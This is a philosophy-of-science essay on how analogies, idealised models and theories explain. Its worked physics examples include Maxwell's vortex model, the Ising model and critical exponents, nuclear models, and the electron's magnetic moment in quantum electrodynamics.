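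In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether. They sent light back and forth along two perpendicular paths, each about 11 metres long, and turned the apparatus. The Earth moves round the Sun at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and the expected effect depends on the square of that fraction. Turning the apparatus should have changed the difference between the paths by the equivalent of

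2 × 11 × (1/10,000)² metres = 0.00022 millimetres,

or about 0.4 of a wavelength. They found less than a twentieth of that. Lorentz could still save the ether by supposing that moving rods contract, but after Einstein's work of 1905 physicists had no use for it.

John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* counts the ether among the failures of reasoning by analogy, along with seas on the moon and heat as a fluid. Sound waves need a medium, so physicists inferred that light waves need one too. The failure is instructive because nobody had been careless. Logicians used to advise that an analogy is safe if a causal link connects the shared property to the one carried over, and the link between a sound wave and its medium is causal. More experiments on sound would only have confirmed that link, so physicists had to test light itself.

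### Maxwell's route to the field equations

Maxwell came to his equations through a series of comparisons, which he treated with unusual caution. Michael Faraday had described electricity and magnetism by lines of force, like the curves that iron filings form around a magnet, but not mathematically. In a paper he read to the Cambridge Philosophical Society in 1855 and 1856, Maxwell described the lines mathematically by treating them as the paths of a flowing fluid.

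Suppose that an incompressible fluid pours steadily out of a point in all directions, at a rate *S*. The same amount must cross every sphere around the point each second. A sphere of radius *r* has an area of 4π*r*², so the speed of the fluid there is

*S* ÷ 4π*r*².

When a fluid flows out evenly in all directions from a point, its speed at twice the distance is a quarter as great. The force from an electric charge falls off in the same way, so Maxwell could let speed stand for force and use what mathematicians knew about fluids.

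Maxwell did not believe in the fluid he used in *On Faraday's Lines of Force*. He wanted a clear physical picture at each step without committing himself to the theory he had borrowed it from. Tripodi (2023), in *Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics*, quotes his definition of a physical analogy as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another". In Maxwell's example, the equations for heat spreading steadily from a source are the same as those for attraction by a distant body. Yet heat passes between neighbouring parts of a material, while most physicists thought attraction acted directly across a distance. The same mathematics could therefore describe quite different mechanisms. Nappo (2021) explains in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* that Maxwell still preferred an analogy to bare formulas because he feared that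 someone who works only with formulas loses sight of the phenomena.

In *On Physical Lines of Force*, published in 1861 and 1862, Maxwell replaced the fluid with a machine. He imagined space full of tiny cells that spin around the magnetic lines of force. Spinning makes a cell bulge at the middle and shorten along its axis, so the lines pull lengthwise and push one another apart, as needed to explain magnetic forces. But neighbouring cells that turn the same way rub against each other. Engineers solve this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears, and Maxwell likewise put layers of small particles between his cells. If two cells spin equally fast, the particles between them turn on the spot. If one spins faster, the particles move along. Maxwell identified this movement with an electric current, which gave him the known relation between currents and magnetism.

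Maxwell then made the cells elastic. In an insulator, such as glass, the particles cannot travel from cell to cell, but an electric force can push them a little way and distort the cells. They move only while the force is growing or shrinking, so a *changing* electric force produces a brief current even where no charge can flow. Physicists call this the displacement current. An elastic material also carries waves, at a speed equal to the square root of the ratio of its stiffness to its density. Maxwell calculated this speed from electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch and an assumption about how the cells stretch, and got 310,740 kilometres a second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 314,858, only 1.3 per cent more. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium.

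Maxwell's 1865 paper left out the cells and idle wheels. He kept a medium, which he took as a "datum" from optics, and assumed only that its parts were connected somehow and obeyed the general laws of dynamics. He stated the theory in twenty equations for twenty quantities and derived the same wave speed from them. The equations also implied that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel and that good electrical conductors should usually be opaque. In his later treatise he wrote that the earlier model had shown only that some mechanism could produce the connections in the electromagnetic field, and that infinitely many others could produce them too.

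Heinrich Hertz, who produced and detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s, went further and said he knew no shorter answer to the question of what Maxwell's theory is than Maxwell's system of equations. Derman makes nearly the same claim about light itself.

### Could Maxwell have done without the machine?

Hertz's remark suggests that the machine was an aid and that physicists lose nothing without it. Maxwell had noticed something like this in André-Marie Ampère. Derman quotes Maxwell's remark that Ampère discovered the law of force between currents, presented a perfect demonstration of it and "removed all traces of the scaffolding".

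Many textbooks derive the displacement current without cells or anything else that spins. Suppose a wire delivers a current of 2 amperes to a metal plate that faces another plate across a gap. Under the older law, the magnetism around the wire depends on the current through any surface whose edge is a loop around the wire. A flat surface cuts the wire, so the current through it is 2 amperes. A surface that bulges out and passes between the plates cuts no wire, so the current through it is zero, which contradicts the first answer. But charge builds up on the plate at 2 coulombs a second, and the electric field in the gap grows with it. If the growing field counts as a current of 2 amperes, both surfaces give the same answer.

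Maxwell's pictures were also incompatible with each other. *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation* (Heimann, 1970) distinguishes two very different physical models in Maxwell's work, both built on ideas from Faraday. In the first, fluid flows along the magnetic lines, and in the second, cells spin around them. Apparently neither model is true, though both helped.

On the other reading, the machine was part of the reasoning. The displacement current first appeared in Maxwell's work as a movement of particles in elastic cells, and he derived the speed of light from the elasticity of those cells. He did not start from the two surfaces. The historian Daniel Siegel argues that Maxwell took the vortices seriously and drew his results from them. Alan Chalmers, a philosopher of science, thinks the machine contributed much less. The machine seems to have helped Maxwell find the theory,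 but even if Siegel is right, it is not evidence for the theory. The evidence came from the speed of light and from Hertz's waves, and it supports the equations whether or not the vortices exist.

Its contribution to understanding is less clear. Kelvin knew the equations but felt he did not understand them, and he never got the mechanical model he wanted. Later physicists learned to see the consequences of the equations directly, much as de Regt would expect. Perhaps the first users of a theory need a comparison more than later users do.

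### When only the words carry over

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy. In the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the property being carried over. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. The pair of wires meets both conditions, but so did the ether, as far as anyone could tell in 1850. Meeting the conditions therefore justifies taking an idea seriously and testing it, but not yet believing it.

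For Norton, a fact about the target must justify the inference. With the wires, the fact is that each obeys Ohm's law separately and their currents add up. Someone who has learned this no longer needs the pipes to work out what a third wire or a thinner one would do, and she understands the circuit itself. The comparison has then transferred understanding, because it led her to a relation she can check and use in the circuit.

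A comparison can fit some measurements closely without explaining them. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms that give off light to tuning forks, and looked for overtones, whose frequencies are whole-number multiples of one basic frequency. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney found that the frequencies of three lines in the hydrogen spectrum are almost exactly in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. But a fourth line, between the last two, falls at about 30.24 on the same scale, so it is not an overtone of the same basic frequency. Quantum theory later explained all four lines without the comparison to tuning forks, which had not shown how an atom produces its light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such a comparison can become so entrenched that researchers produce data to suit it.

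A single comparison may help us understand one part of a thing but give us only words for another. Physicists can still use the idea of a wave to predict what two beams of light will do when they meet. "Displacement" once referred to particles shifting in elastic cells. Physicists still speak of a displacement current in empty space, where there are no particles to shift, and a student can infer nothing from the name that the equations don't already give her.

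## Can a simplified or false model explain without resting on a comparison?

Derman claims that a model conveys only what its object is partly like. Billiard balls, the ether and Maxwell's spinning cells all fit this claim, but idealised models may not, because physicists make them by simplifying or distorting the object itself. If such a model can explain without a comparison, the claim is too broad.

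The Ising model is a hard case for him. It misdescribes nearly everything about a fluid but predicts one of its properties very accurately, while a model that resembles a fluid much more closely gets that property wrong.

### A fluid made of spins

Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising devised the model in the 1920s as an account of magnets. It consists of a regular grid with a "spin" at every point, which can only point up (*s* = +1) or down (*s* = −1). Its energy is

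*E* = −*J* Σ *sᵢsⱼ* − *h* Σ *sᵢ*.

The sum with *J* runs over all pairs of neighbouring spins, and *J* sets how strongly neighbours tend to line up. The sum with *h* runs over all the spins, and *h* is the strength of an outside magnetic field. Take four spins at the corners of a square, with no field. If all four point up, each of the four neighbouring pairs contributes −*J*, so the energy is −4*J*. If one spin flips, two pairs are aligned and two are opposed, so the energy is zero. The flip takes 4*J* of energy, which heat can supply. In a large three-dimensional grid, most spins line up at low temperatures and the grid is magnetic. Above a critical temperature, as many spins point up as down.

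Physicists use the magnet model to describe a fluid by treating each up spin as a small cell of space that holds a molecule and each down spin as an empty cell. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang showed in 1952 that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A grid with mostly up spins represents a liquid, and one with mostly down spins represents a vapour. The difference between liquid and vapour disappears at the critical temperature, as it does in real fluids.

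These "molecules" have no shape or speed, sit only at the points of a grid, and attract only their nearest neighbours. Even so, *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) notes that nobody has solved the model exactly in three dimensions.

Just below the critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows a simple rule:

density difference ∝ (*T*c − *T*)^β.

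Johannes van der Waals's nineteenth-century model of a fluid gives the critical exponent β a value of 0.5. The molecules in his model take up room and attract one another, but each responds only to the average pull of all the others, so physicists call it a mean-field model. The three-dimensional Ising model gives about 0.326. If a fluid warms from 1 degree below its critical temperature to 0.01 degrees below, the density difference between liquid and vapor shrinks by a factor of 10 with an exponent of 0.5, but only by a factor of about 4.5 with 0.326.

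| Model or substance | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field model | 0.5 |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.326 |
| Xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride, measured | 0.321 to 0.328 |
| Isobutyric acid mixed with water, measured | 0.328 |
| Heisenberg model (spins can point in any direction), three dimensions | 0.365 |

### How good is the match?

For most of the twentieth century the match looked poor, because experimenters kept finding values near 0.35, which fitted neither model. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, explain that the simple rule holds only very close to the critical temperature, and many experimenters had used data from as far as 5 per cent away. Closer to that temperature, a fluid compresses so easily that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom of the container than at the top.

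Hocken and Moldover, in *Ising critical exponents in real fluids*, used that nuisance to make their measurements. They passed light through a thin cell of fluid and worked out the density at each height from the pattern the light made. Their thermostat could reproduce a temperature to within 20 millionths of a degree, so they could work within 0.005 per cent of the critical temperature. The table's measured exponents for the three pure fluids come from this work.

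The agreement was a weaker test in 1977 than it looks, because theorists then had two values of β for the Ising model, 0.3125 and 0.325, from different methods. Levelt Sengers and colleagues admitted that they preferred 0.325 only because the fluids fitted it better. Later calculations removed this weakness. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, derived the model's properties from mathematical consistency conditions, without using measurements on fluids. Their results imply that β is 0.3264.

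Van der Waals's model resembles xenon more closely than a grid of spins does, because its molecules have a size and can be anywhere in the container. If models explained by overall resemblance, his should have done better than the grid.

### Why the details stop mattering

Far from the critical point, the density at one place in a fluid affects the density only a few molecules away. Near the critical point, patches of higher and lower density grow far larger than the range of the forces between molecules. These patches scatter light, which makes the fluid look milky. Since each patch contains a huge number of molecules, the details of any one molecule's forces hardly affect how the patches behave.

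Leo Kadanoff turned this idea into a procedure in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson developed it into a method of calculation, the renormalisation group, in 1971. One version uses majority rule. It divides the grid into blocks of two by two by two spins and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of its eight spins do, with a coin toss for ties. It then shrinks the grid so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.

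A patch that was 100 spins wide is now 50 wide. Patches get smaller as the temperature moves away from the critical temperature, so the new grid behaves like the old one at a temperature further from critical. The results of Chang and colleagues imply that each step multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3.005 and the average spin by 1.432. The exponent is therefore 0.3264, because 3.005 raised to that power is 1.432.

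Other details of the forces fade as the steps repeat. A detail that loses half its strength at each step, for example, has about a thousandth of it left after ten. Systems that start with different details but sit exactly at their critical points can therefore end in the same state, a "fixed point" that further steps leave unchanged. Systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class and share the same exponents.

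When forces have a short range, the universality class depends only on the number of dimensions and on how many numbers it takes to describe the order that appears below the critical temperature. One number is enough for a fluid, where it is the density difference, and for an Ising magnet. The Heisenberg model takes three, because its spins can point anywhere in space, and its exponent differs. *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* explains that mean-field exponents are correct for the Ising model above four dimensions, because each site has so many others nearby that their influence averages out. Van der Waals left out fluctuations, which have to be included to get the exponents right for three-dimensional fluids.

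### Do minimal models explain by resemblance?

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use such cases to argue against the common view that a model explains because it shares the relevant features with what it models. They argue that these models explain because there is an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant. They describe a minimal model, in the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld's words, as one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics".

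Their main example is the lattice gas automaton. Particles move one step at a time on a hexagonal grid, in one of six directions. When particles collide head-on, so that their total momentum is zero, they all turn by 60 degrees. Nothing in water behaves like this. Yet with thousands of particles and some averaging, the automaton reproduces the way water flows smoothly through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. Renormalisation shows that it belongs to the same universality class as real fluids. In every member of this class, particles affect only those nearby, their number and total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special.

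Critics reply that these features are then what explains the behaviour. Lange (2015) argues in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* that Batterman and Rice's account threatens to become a common-features account, because reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature the systems share. Scientists do not explain a simple model by the behaviour of a real fluid, so he also asks why the automaton should explain the water, and not the reverse, if they are connected only by belonging to the same class.

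Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, adds that renormalisation shows that the details are irrelevant but not why. It also doesn't show why a liquid crystal has a special direction and water doesn't, which one has to look at the molecules to explain. Liquid crystal molecules are often rods that tend to line up, and when they do, the ordinary equations of fluid flow need extra terms. This case supports the critics because the behaviour changes when one of the three shared features is missing.

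McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they want to explain why many different systems behave alike, rather than why a single system behaves as it does. On his reading, neither the automaton nor the water explains the other. Someone who knew only that their curves were similar could not rule out a mathematical coincidence, or tell how far to trust the automaton elsewhere. Renormalisation provides the reason to trust it. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice draws from this the practical rule that scientists may use an idealised model to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class.

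Much of this dispute seems to come from asking two questions at once. The first is why xenon has an exponent of about 0.326. One can answer it by citing xenon's three dimensions, its short-range forces and the single number that distinguishes its liquid from its vapour. The critics are right that these matter, because changing any of them can change the exponent. The second question is why xenon and a magnet have the *same* exponent, and answering it also requires the argument about blocks.

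Neither answer helps Derman much, because the features the critics point to are plain facts about xenon. Physicists can say that xenon atoms attract one another only at short range without comparing xenon to a magnet.

Batterman and Rice's other example contains no comparison. The biologist Ronald Fisher asked why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarcer, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren. That tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse if females are scarcer. Fisher's argument leaves out nearly everything about the animals, and it gives equal numbers only if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, but he was still describing the breeding populations themselves.

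### What the falsehoods contribute

The Ising model falsely represents xenon atoms as sitting on a grid. Philosophers disagree about whether this falsehood is part of the understanding people gain from the model or only helps them reach it.

Strevens's answer, that an idealisation marks what makes no difference, suits the grid well, since physicists can swap one grid for another and get the same exponent. But this holds only for the exponent. The critical temperature, in units of *J* divided by Boltzmann's constant, is about 4.5 on a simple cubic grid and about 6.4 with an extra spin in the centre of each cube, so anyone predicting it can't treat the choice of grid as harmless. Whether an idealisation makes a difference depends on the question, and a person who takes the model from one question to another may carry over an error. Rice's more general doubt is that models may distort so much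 that nobody can sort them into accurate and inaccurate parts.

Elgin gives falsehoods a larger role. She calls some of them "felicitous" because they draw attention to a feature that the model shares with its object, as a paint sample on a card shows a buyer the colour of the paint in the tin. In her view, the Ising model makes it easy to see how interactions between neighbours alone can produce order across a whole system, which is hard to notice in a jar of xenon. Her account is closer to Derman's than Batterman and Rice's is, since she thinks people learn from a model through a feature it shares with its object. But the card and the tin contain the same colour, which is more than a partial resemblance.

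Khalifa defends the link between understanding and truth. In his view, scientists can accept an idealisation for the sake of a calculation without believing it, as long as the explanation they end up with is approximately true. He and Emily Sullivan have argued that any understanding an idealised model provides comes from its true parts, and that its false parts offer convenience.

The Ising model supports this up to a point. No particular grid is essential, because another member of the class would do, but people need *some* simplified system because nobody can calculate the exponent by following every atom in a sample of xenon. Khalifa and Sullivan can treat that need as a matter of convenience. Elgin would answer that human understanding consists partly in handling simplified systems well. The two sides may agree about all the physics and disagree only about how far the tools a person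 uses count as part of what she understands.

Insa Lawler and Sullivan draw a distinction that makes a model's falsehoods less of a threat to the truth of an explanation. Sometimes a model is itself an explanation, or part of one. In other cases, scientists use a model to discover an explanation that they can state without it. Lawler and Sullivan call these explanations "model-induced", and they argue that several famous examples of explanation by false models are of this kind. The explanation of xenon's exponent seems to be one too, since we can state it in terms of dimensions, forces and fluctuations without mentioning spins.

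Beisbart draws a similar distinction for neural networks that make scientific predictions. A weather network could explain a storm by itself only if it contained an explanation that its users accepted and could reason with. Users usually do not know whether it contains one. But they can still use the network in a longer investigation to find facts that belong in an explanation of the weather, much as physicists used the grid.

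### Two incompatible models of the nucleus

Physicists know which false assumptions they can drop from the Ising model. This is less clear in nuclear physics, because its two best-known models make opposite assumptions about the nucleus.

One treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Its protons and neutrons attract only their near neighbours, as molecules do in water. Suppose a nucleus has *A* particles, of which *Z* are protons. In one common version, the energy needed to pull it completely apart, in millions of electronvolts, is

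*B* = 15.75*A* − 17.8*A*^(2/3) − 0.711*Z*²/*A*^(1/3) − 23.7(*A* − 2*Z*)²/*A*.

The term with 15.75 represents the attraction between neighbouring particles. The term with 17.8 corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the term with 0.711 represents the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth term, a penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, comes from quantum mechanics and has no counterpart in a drop of water. Physicists fit the four numbers to measured nuclei. A further term, for particles that pair up, adds less than 1 in the cases below.

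For uranium-238, the formula gives 1,804, and the measured value is 1,802. The formula also shows why uranium can release energy by splitting. If the nucleus splits into two halves, the surface term grows from 684 to 861, because two small drops have more surface than one large one. But the repulsion term shrinks from 971 to 612, and the other two main terms stay the same. The split therefore releases about 182, close to the real figure of about 200.

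For lead-208, the formula gives a binding energy of 1,624 MeV, but the measured value is 1,636 MeV. This error is almost five times the one for uranium, and it is part of a pattern. Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 or 82 protons or neutrons, or 126 neutrons, and lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. Drops of liquid are not unusually stable at particular numbers of molecules.

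In 1949, Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen used the shell model to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. In this model, each particle moves almost freely through the nucleus in one of a set of orbits, which fill up in groups called shells. Full shells make a nucleus stable, as they do for the electrons in a noble gas. To get the right numbers, they had to add a strong link between each particle's spin and its orbit. The shell model explains lead's extra stability, but it is poor for picturing how a whole nucleus stretches and splits.

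Models of the nucleus contradict one another, since a particle cannot both jostle its neighbours constantly and pass through them almost undisturbed. Margaret Morrison thinks this inconsistency shows that physicists lack a proper theoretical understanding of the nucleus, whereas different models of turbulence can complement one another without much trouble. She doubts that it helps to call the nuclear models different perspectives on one thing, because they disagree about what that thing is like.

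Part of the contradiction can be removed, because two nuclear particles of the same kind cannot occupy the same quantum state. If two of them collided in a low-energy nucleus, they would have to move into empty states, but the states within reach are already full. Strong forces can therefore produce few collisions, and the particles can move almost freely. Physicists can then give up the liquid-drop model's mistaken comparison with jostling molecules and keep its correct claim that the forces have a short reach.

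The two models are also more informative together than alone. The drop formula favours a split into equal halves, but uranium usually splits into one larger and one smaller piece, and physicists trace this preference to shells. Without the drop formula, they would have had no smooth trend from which lead deviated by 12. A mismatch like that can show that a model leaves something out, but another account is needed to identify what is missing.

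### What a model takes from elsewhere

The nuclear models did not simply follow from quantum theory. Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argue that this is normal. Scientists put models together from bits of theory, measurements, mathematical shortcuts and comparisons, so a model is partly independent of both theory and data. Morgan and Morrison think this independence lets scientists use models as instruments to investigate theories as well as the world.

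Derman classifies whole accounts as models or theories. If Morgan and Morrison are right, it makes more sense to remove the comparison from each part of an account and see what remains. Doing so leaves nothing of the apartment estimate but keeps the explanation of xenon's exponent intact.

The liquid drop model falls between these two cases. Its surface term holds for nuclei without any comparison to liquids, because particles at the edge of anything with short-range forces have fewer neighbours. But when Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission in 1939, they pictured the nucleus growing longer, forming a waist and dividing. Physicists knew that drops do this but did not yet know that nuclei do, so their understanding of fission rested on the comparison until they could calculate and test the process for nuclei.

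Derman could answer that the renormalisation group is a theory, and that the Ising model explains nothing without it. That is partly right, because the number 0.326, calculated for a grid of spins, is not by itself a reason to expect the same number in xenon. But knowing that xenon belongs to a universality class does not give its exponent. To get the number, physicists still have to calculate with a simplified member of the class, which need not resemble xenon.

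## Does any theory describe its subject absolutely?

Derman claims more for theories than for models. He writes that "an electron is the Dirac equation". Physicists can check this because the equation predicts how strong a magnet the electron is.

### The electron as a magnet

A circling charge acts as a magnet. Suppose a charge *e* with mass *m* goes round a ring of radius *r* at speed *v*. It passes each point *v*/2π*r* times a second, so it forms a current of *ev*/2π*r*. The strength of a current loop as a magnet is its current times its area:

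(*ev*/2π*r*) × π*r*² = *evr*/2.

The angular momentum of the charge is *mvr*, so its magnetism is *e*/2*m* times its angular momentum. For other particles, physicists multiply this ratio by a number *g*, which is 1 for the circling charge. Even an electron at rest has angular momentum, which is called spin. Dirac's equation gives the electron a *g* of exactly 2, whereas a tiny turning ball with its charge and mass spread out in the same way would have a *g* of 1.

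The true value is slightly larger. Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, describe how they held a single electron in a magnetic field and cooled it to its lowest quantum states. The electron circles in the field at one frequency and its spin turns at another. The ratio of the spin frequency to the circling frequency is *g*/2, whatever the strength of the field, so the two would be equal if *g* were 2. In fact the electron circled about 149 billion times a second, and its spin turned about 173 million times a second faster:

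173 million ÷ 149 billion ≈ 0.00116.

Their final figure for *g*/2 is 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The review *100 years of spin* (2026) still lists it as the most precise. It differs from Dirac's value by only 0.116 per cent, but that difference is about nine billion times the measurement's uncertainty.

Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electrons and light, accounts for the gap. Dirac treated the magnetic field as a fixed background. In quantum electrodynamics the electron also interacts with its own electromagnetic field, for example by emitting a photon and absorbing it again. The strength of this interaction depends on the fine-structure constant, α, which is about 1/137.036, and the result is a series:

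*g*/2 = 1 + 0.5(α/π) − 0.3285(α/π)² + 1.181(α/π)³ − …

| Terms included | *g*/2 |
|---|---|
| Dirac's equation alone | 1 |
| With the first correction | 1.001161410 |
| With the second | 1.001159637 |
| With the third | 1.001159652 |
| Measured | 1.001159652 |

Further terms are much harder to calculate. The fifth correction involves 12,672 diagrams, each standing for a complicated integral. For several years, two calculations of it disagreed by nearly five standard deviations. In *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2024), Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues traced the disagreement to small numerical errors in 98 of their own integrals. Correcting them changed *g*/2 by about 5 parts in 100 trillion, less than half the uncertainty of the measurement.

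When the theory includes small contributions from other particles, it agrees with experiment to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. That is like knowing the distance to the Moon to within a third of a millimetre. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, explain that measurements of α limit this comparison. The two best, made with caesium and rubidium atoms, disagree by more than five standard deviations. According to *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026), the measured magnetism is below the prediction based on the caesium value and above the one based on the rubidium value. Nobody knows yet whether there is a real discrepancy between theory and experiment.

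The claim that an electron is the Dirac equation is false if read literally, because the equation's value for the electron's magnetic moment is off by about one part in 860. Physicists still use the equation, but no longer to describe a single electron, as Dirac did. In quantum electrodynamics it governs a field that extends through all of space, and electrons and positrons are both states of that field.

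### What became of the Dirac sea

Dirac needed his sea because otherwise an electron could fall to lower and lower negative energies, giving off light without end. Two electrons cannot share a quantum state, so if the sea fills every negative-energy state, no other electron can fall into it. But the sea has infinite negative charge, which physicists had to ignore in their calculations. It also did not make clear what the holes were, and Dirac at first took them for protons.

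The Dirac sea cannot explain antiparticles in general. Some particles can share a state, so they could never fill a sea. In 1934 Wolfgang Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed that a quantum field theory of such particles also has antiparticles. Field theory treats the positron as a particle with positive energy rather than as a hole in the sea. Semiconductor physics still uses the picture of a sea, because electrons in a semiconductor do fill a set of states, and the holes they leave behind carry current.

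Another picture has partly replaced it. Gabrielse and Venanzoni attribute the gap between *g* and 2 to "empty space" that is full of particles and antiparticles that exist extremely briefly. This picture may help a reader accept that a vacuum can affect an electron, but physicists calculate the digits of *g* from the series.

### Light that Maxwell's equations do not allow

The claim "light is Maxwell's equations" fails a similar test. The usual evidence for photons is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Thorn, Neel and colleagues (2004), in *Observing the quantum behavior of light in an undergraduate laboratory*, warn that this effect does not prove that photons exist, because Willis Lamb and Marlan Scully explained it in the 1960s with quantised atoms and a classical light wave.

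A better test uses a half-silvered mirror, which splits a classical wave into two equal halves and sends each to a detector. Suppose each detector clicks in 1 per cent of short time windows. If the wave is steady, they should click together in 1 per cent of 1 per cent of windows, or one in 10,000. If the wave fluctuates, they should click together more often, because both halves brighten at once. No classical wave can make joint clicks rarer than chance.

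Thorn and colleagues used a crystal that turns one photon into two, so they could detect one and know when to expect the other at the mirror. They found joint clicks at 0.0177 times the rate expected by chance, with an uncertainty of 0.0026. The theory of photons predicts no joint clicks for a single photon, since it can be detected only once, and accidental coincidences account for the ones they found.

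Maxwell's equations also imply that two beams of light pass through each other unchanged, but quantum electrodynamics allows photons to scatter off one another, though very rarely. The ATLAS team at the particle physics laboratory CERN looked for this scattering using lead nuclei. When the nuclei pass each other at nearly the speed of light, their electric fields act like intense beams of photons. In *Evidence for light-by-light scattering in heavy-ion collisions with the ATLAS detector* (2017), the team reported 13 candidate events, compared with about 2.6 expected from other causes. More data raised the significance to 8.2 standard deviations, according to *Electroweak, QCD and flavour physics studies with ATLAS data from Run 2* (2024).

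Maxwell's equations are still extremely accurate for designing a radio mast. The mast emits enormous numbers of photons, but its fields are far too weak for them to scatter off each other noticeably.

### Theories that hold within a range

Physicists call a theory effective if it holds within a stated range of energies or sizes. Higher energies correspond to smaller sizes, because particles with more energy have shorter wavelengths and can reveal finer detail.

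Fermi's account of radioactive decay, which Derman lists among the ingredients of the Standard Model, is an effective theory. Fermi treated a decay as an event at a single point. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between the others. Its mass corresponds to an energy of about 80 GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton. At an energy of *E* GeV, the error in Fermi's theory is of the order of

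(*E*/80)².

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays at about 0.1 GeV, so the error is around 1.6 parts in a million. At 80 GeV, the error is as large as the answer. Even before physicists knew of the W boson, they could tell that the theory must fail at some energy, because it gives probabilities above 100 per cent for some collisions at several hundred GeV.

Fermi's theory works at low energies because the details of the W boson hardly matter there, showing up as one measured constant and some tiny corrections. Kadanoff's blocks of spins lose their small-scale details in much the same way. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), a history of the idea, describes how Steven Weinberg, one of the founders of the Standard Model, came to it in the mid-1970s. He drew on Wilson's methods and on a theorem by Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone about the effects of heavy particles at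 low energies.

In *Effective Field Theory, Past and Future* (2009), Weinberg treats the Standard Model and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as the leading terms of an effective theory. In *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* (2021), he calls the Standard Model an approximation to a fundamental theory "about which we know very little". There are good reasons to expect a more fundamental theory: the Standard Model leaves out gravity, and Fan and colleagues add that it does not identify dark matter or explain why so much matter survived the Big Bang. Still, Weinberg also reports calculations suggesting that the effective theory of gravity and matter might itself be fundamental and hold at all energies.

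As Derman says, the Standard Model doesn't describe quarks by likening them to something else, but most physicists expect that it doesn't match its subject exactly. Even the electron may have parts, which would shift the value of *g*. On one simple assumption about these parts, the current agreement between the predicted and measured values of *g* means that the electron's radius is below 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Comparing the two values would not have revealed smaller parts.

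### Discarded theories

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had once been successful but whose central objects, such as caloric, phlogiston and the ether, do not exist. He argued that because so many false theories had succeeded, the success of present theories is poor evidence that they are true. A critic can shorten the list by counting only theories that predicted something new, but the ether stays on it because Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light implied that the shadow of a small disc has a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot.

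John Worrall replied in 1989 with a view called structural realism, on which science keeps the relations that equations describe even when it gives up the objects. Fresnel worked out in the 1820s how much light a glass surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. For light that hits the surface head-on, the fraction is

((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²,

where *n* is the refractive index. For glass *n* is about 1.5, which gives (0.5/2.5)², or 4 per cent. Maxwell's theory yields the same formula without an elastic ether.

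Fresnel's formula is an unusually favorable example, since many equations survive only as approximations. The mathematician Max Newman also raised an older objection. Any large enough collection of things has *some* set of relations with a given structure, so a realist who claims to know only structure claims very little. To say more, she must specify which relations she means, and then she is again describing what the world contains.

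Other realists say that successful theories are approximately true. This works well for numbers, since Dirac's value of 2 is close to 2.00232 and an effective theory comes with an estimate of its error. It works less well for objects, because Fresnel's figure of 4 per cent is right but the elastic ether his theory assumed does not exist. Derman meant "absolute" to cover what a thing is, and the realists' replies give the least support to that part of a theory.

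### Do theories need models to reach the world?

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has argued since the 1980s that fundamental laws are true of idealised models and apply to real things only through them. The measurement of *g* supports her view. Fan and colleagues kept their electron in a metal cavity, which shifts the frequency at which the electron circles. To correct for this, they first modelled the cavity as a perfect cylinder, though the real one had slits and flaws, and then replaced the calculated values for 72 of its radiation patterns with measured ones. This correction is one of the two main sources of uncertainty in the most precise test of any theory in physics.

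But the perfect cylinder is an idealisation, not a comparison with something familiar, and the experimenters could check it. They measured *g* at 11 magnetic field strengths, each of which needed a different correction, and the corrected results agreed. Cartwright's argument gives a reason to doubt that a law holds where nobody can build such a model, as with a banknote blowing about in a city square, but no reason to think that the law depends on a comparison with something familiar.

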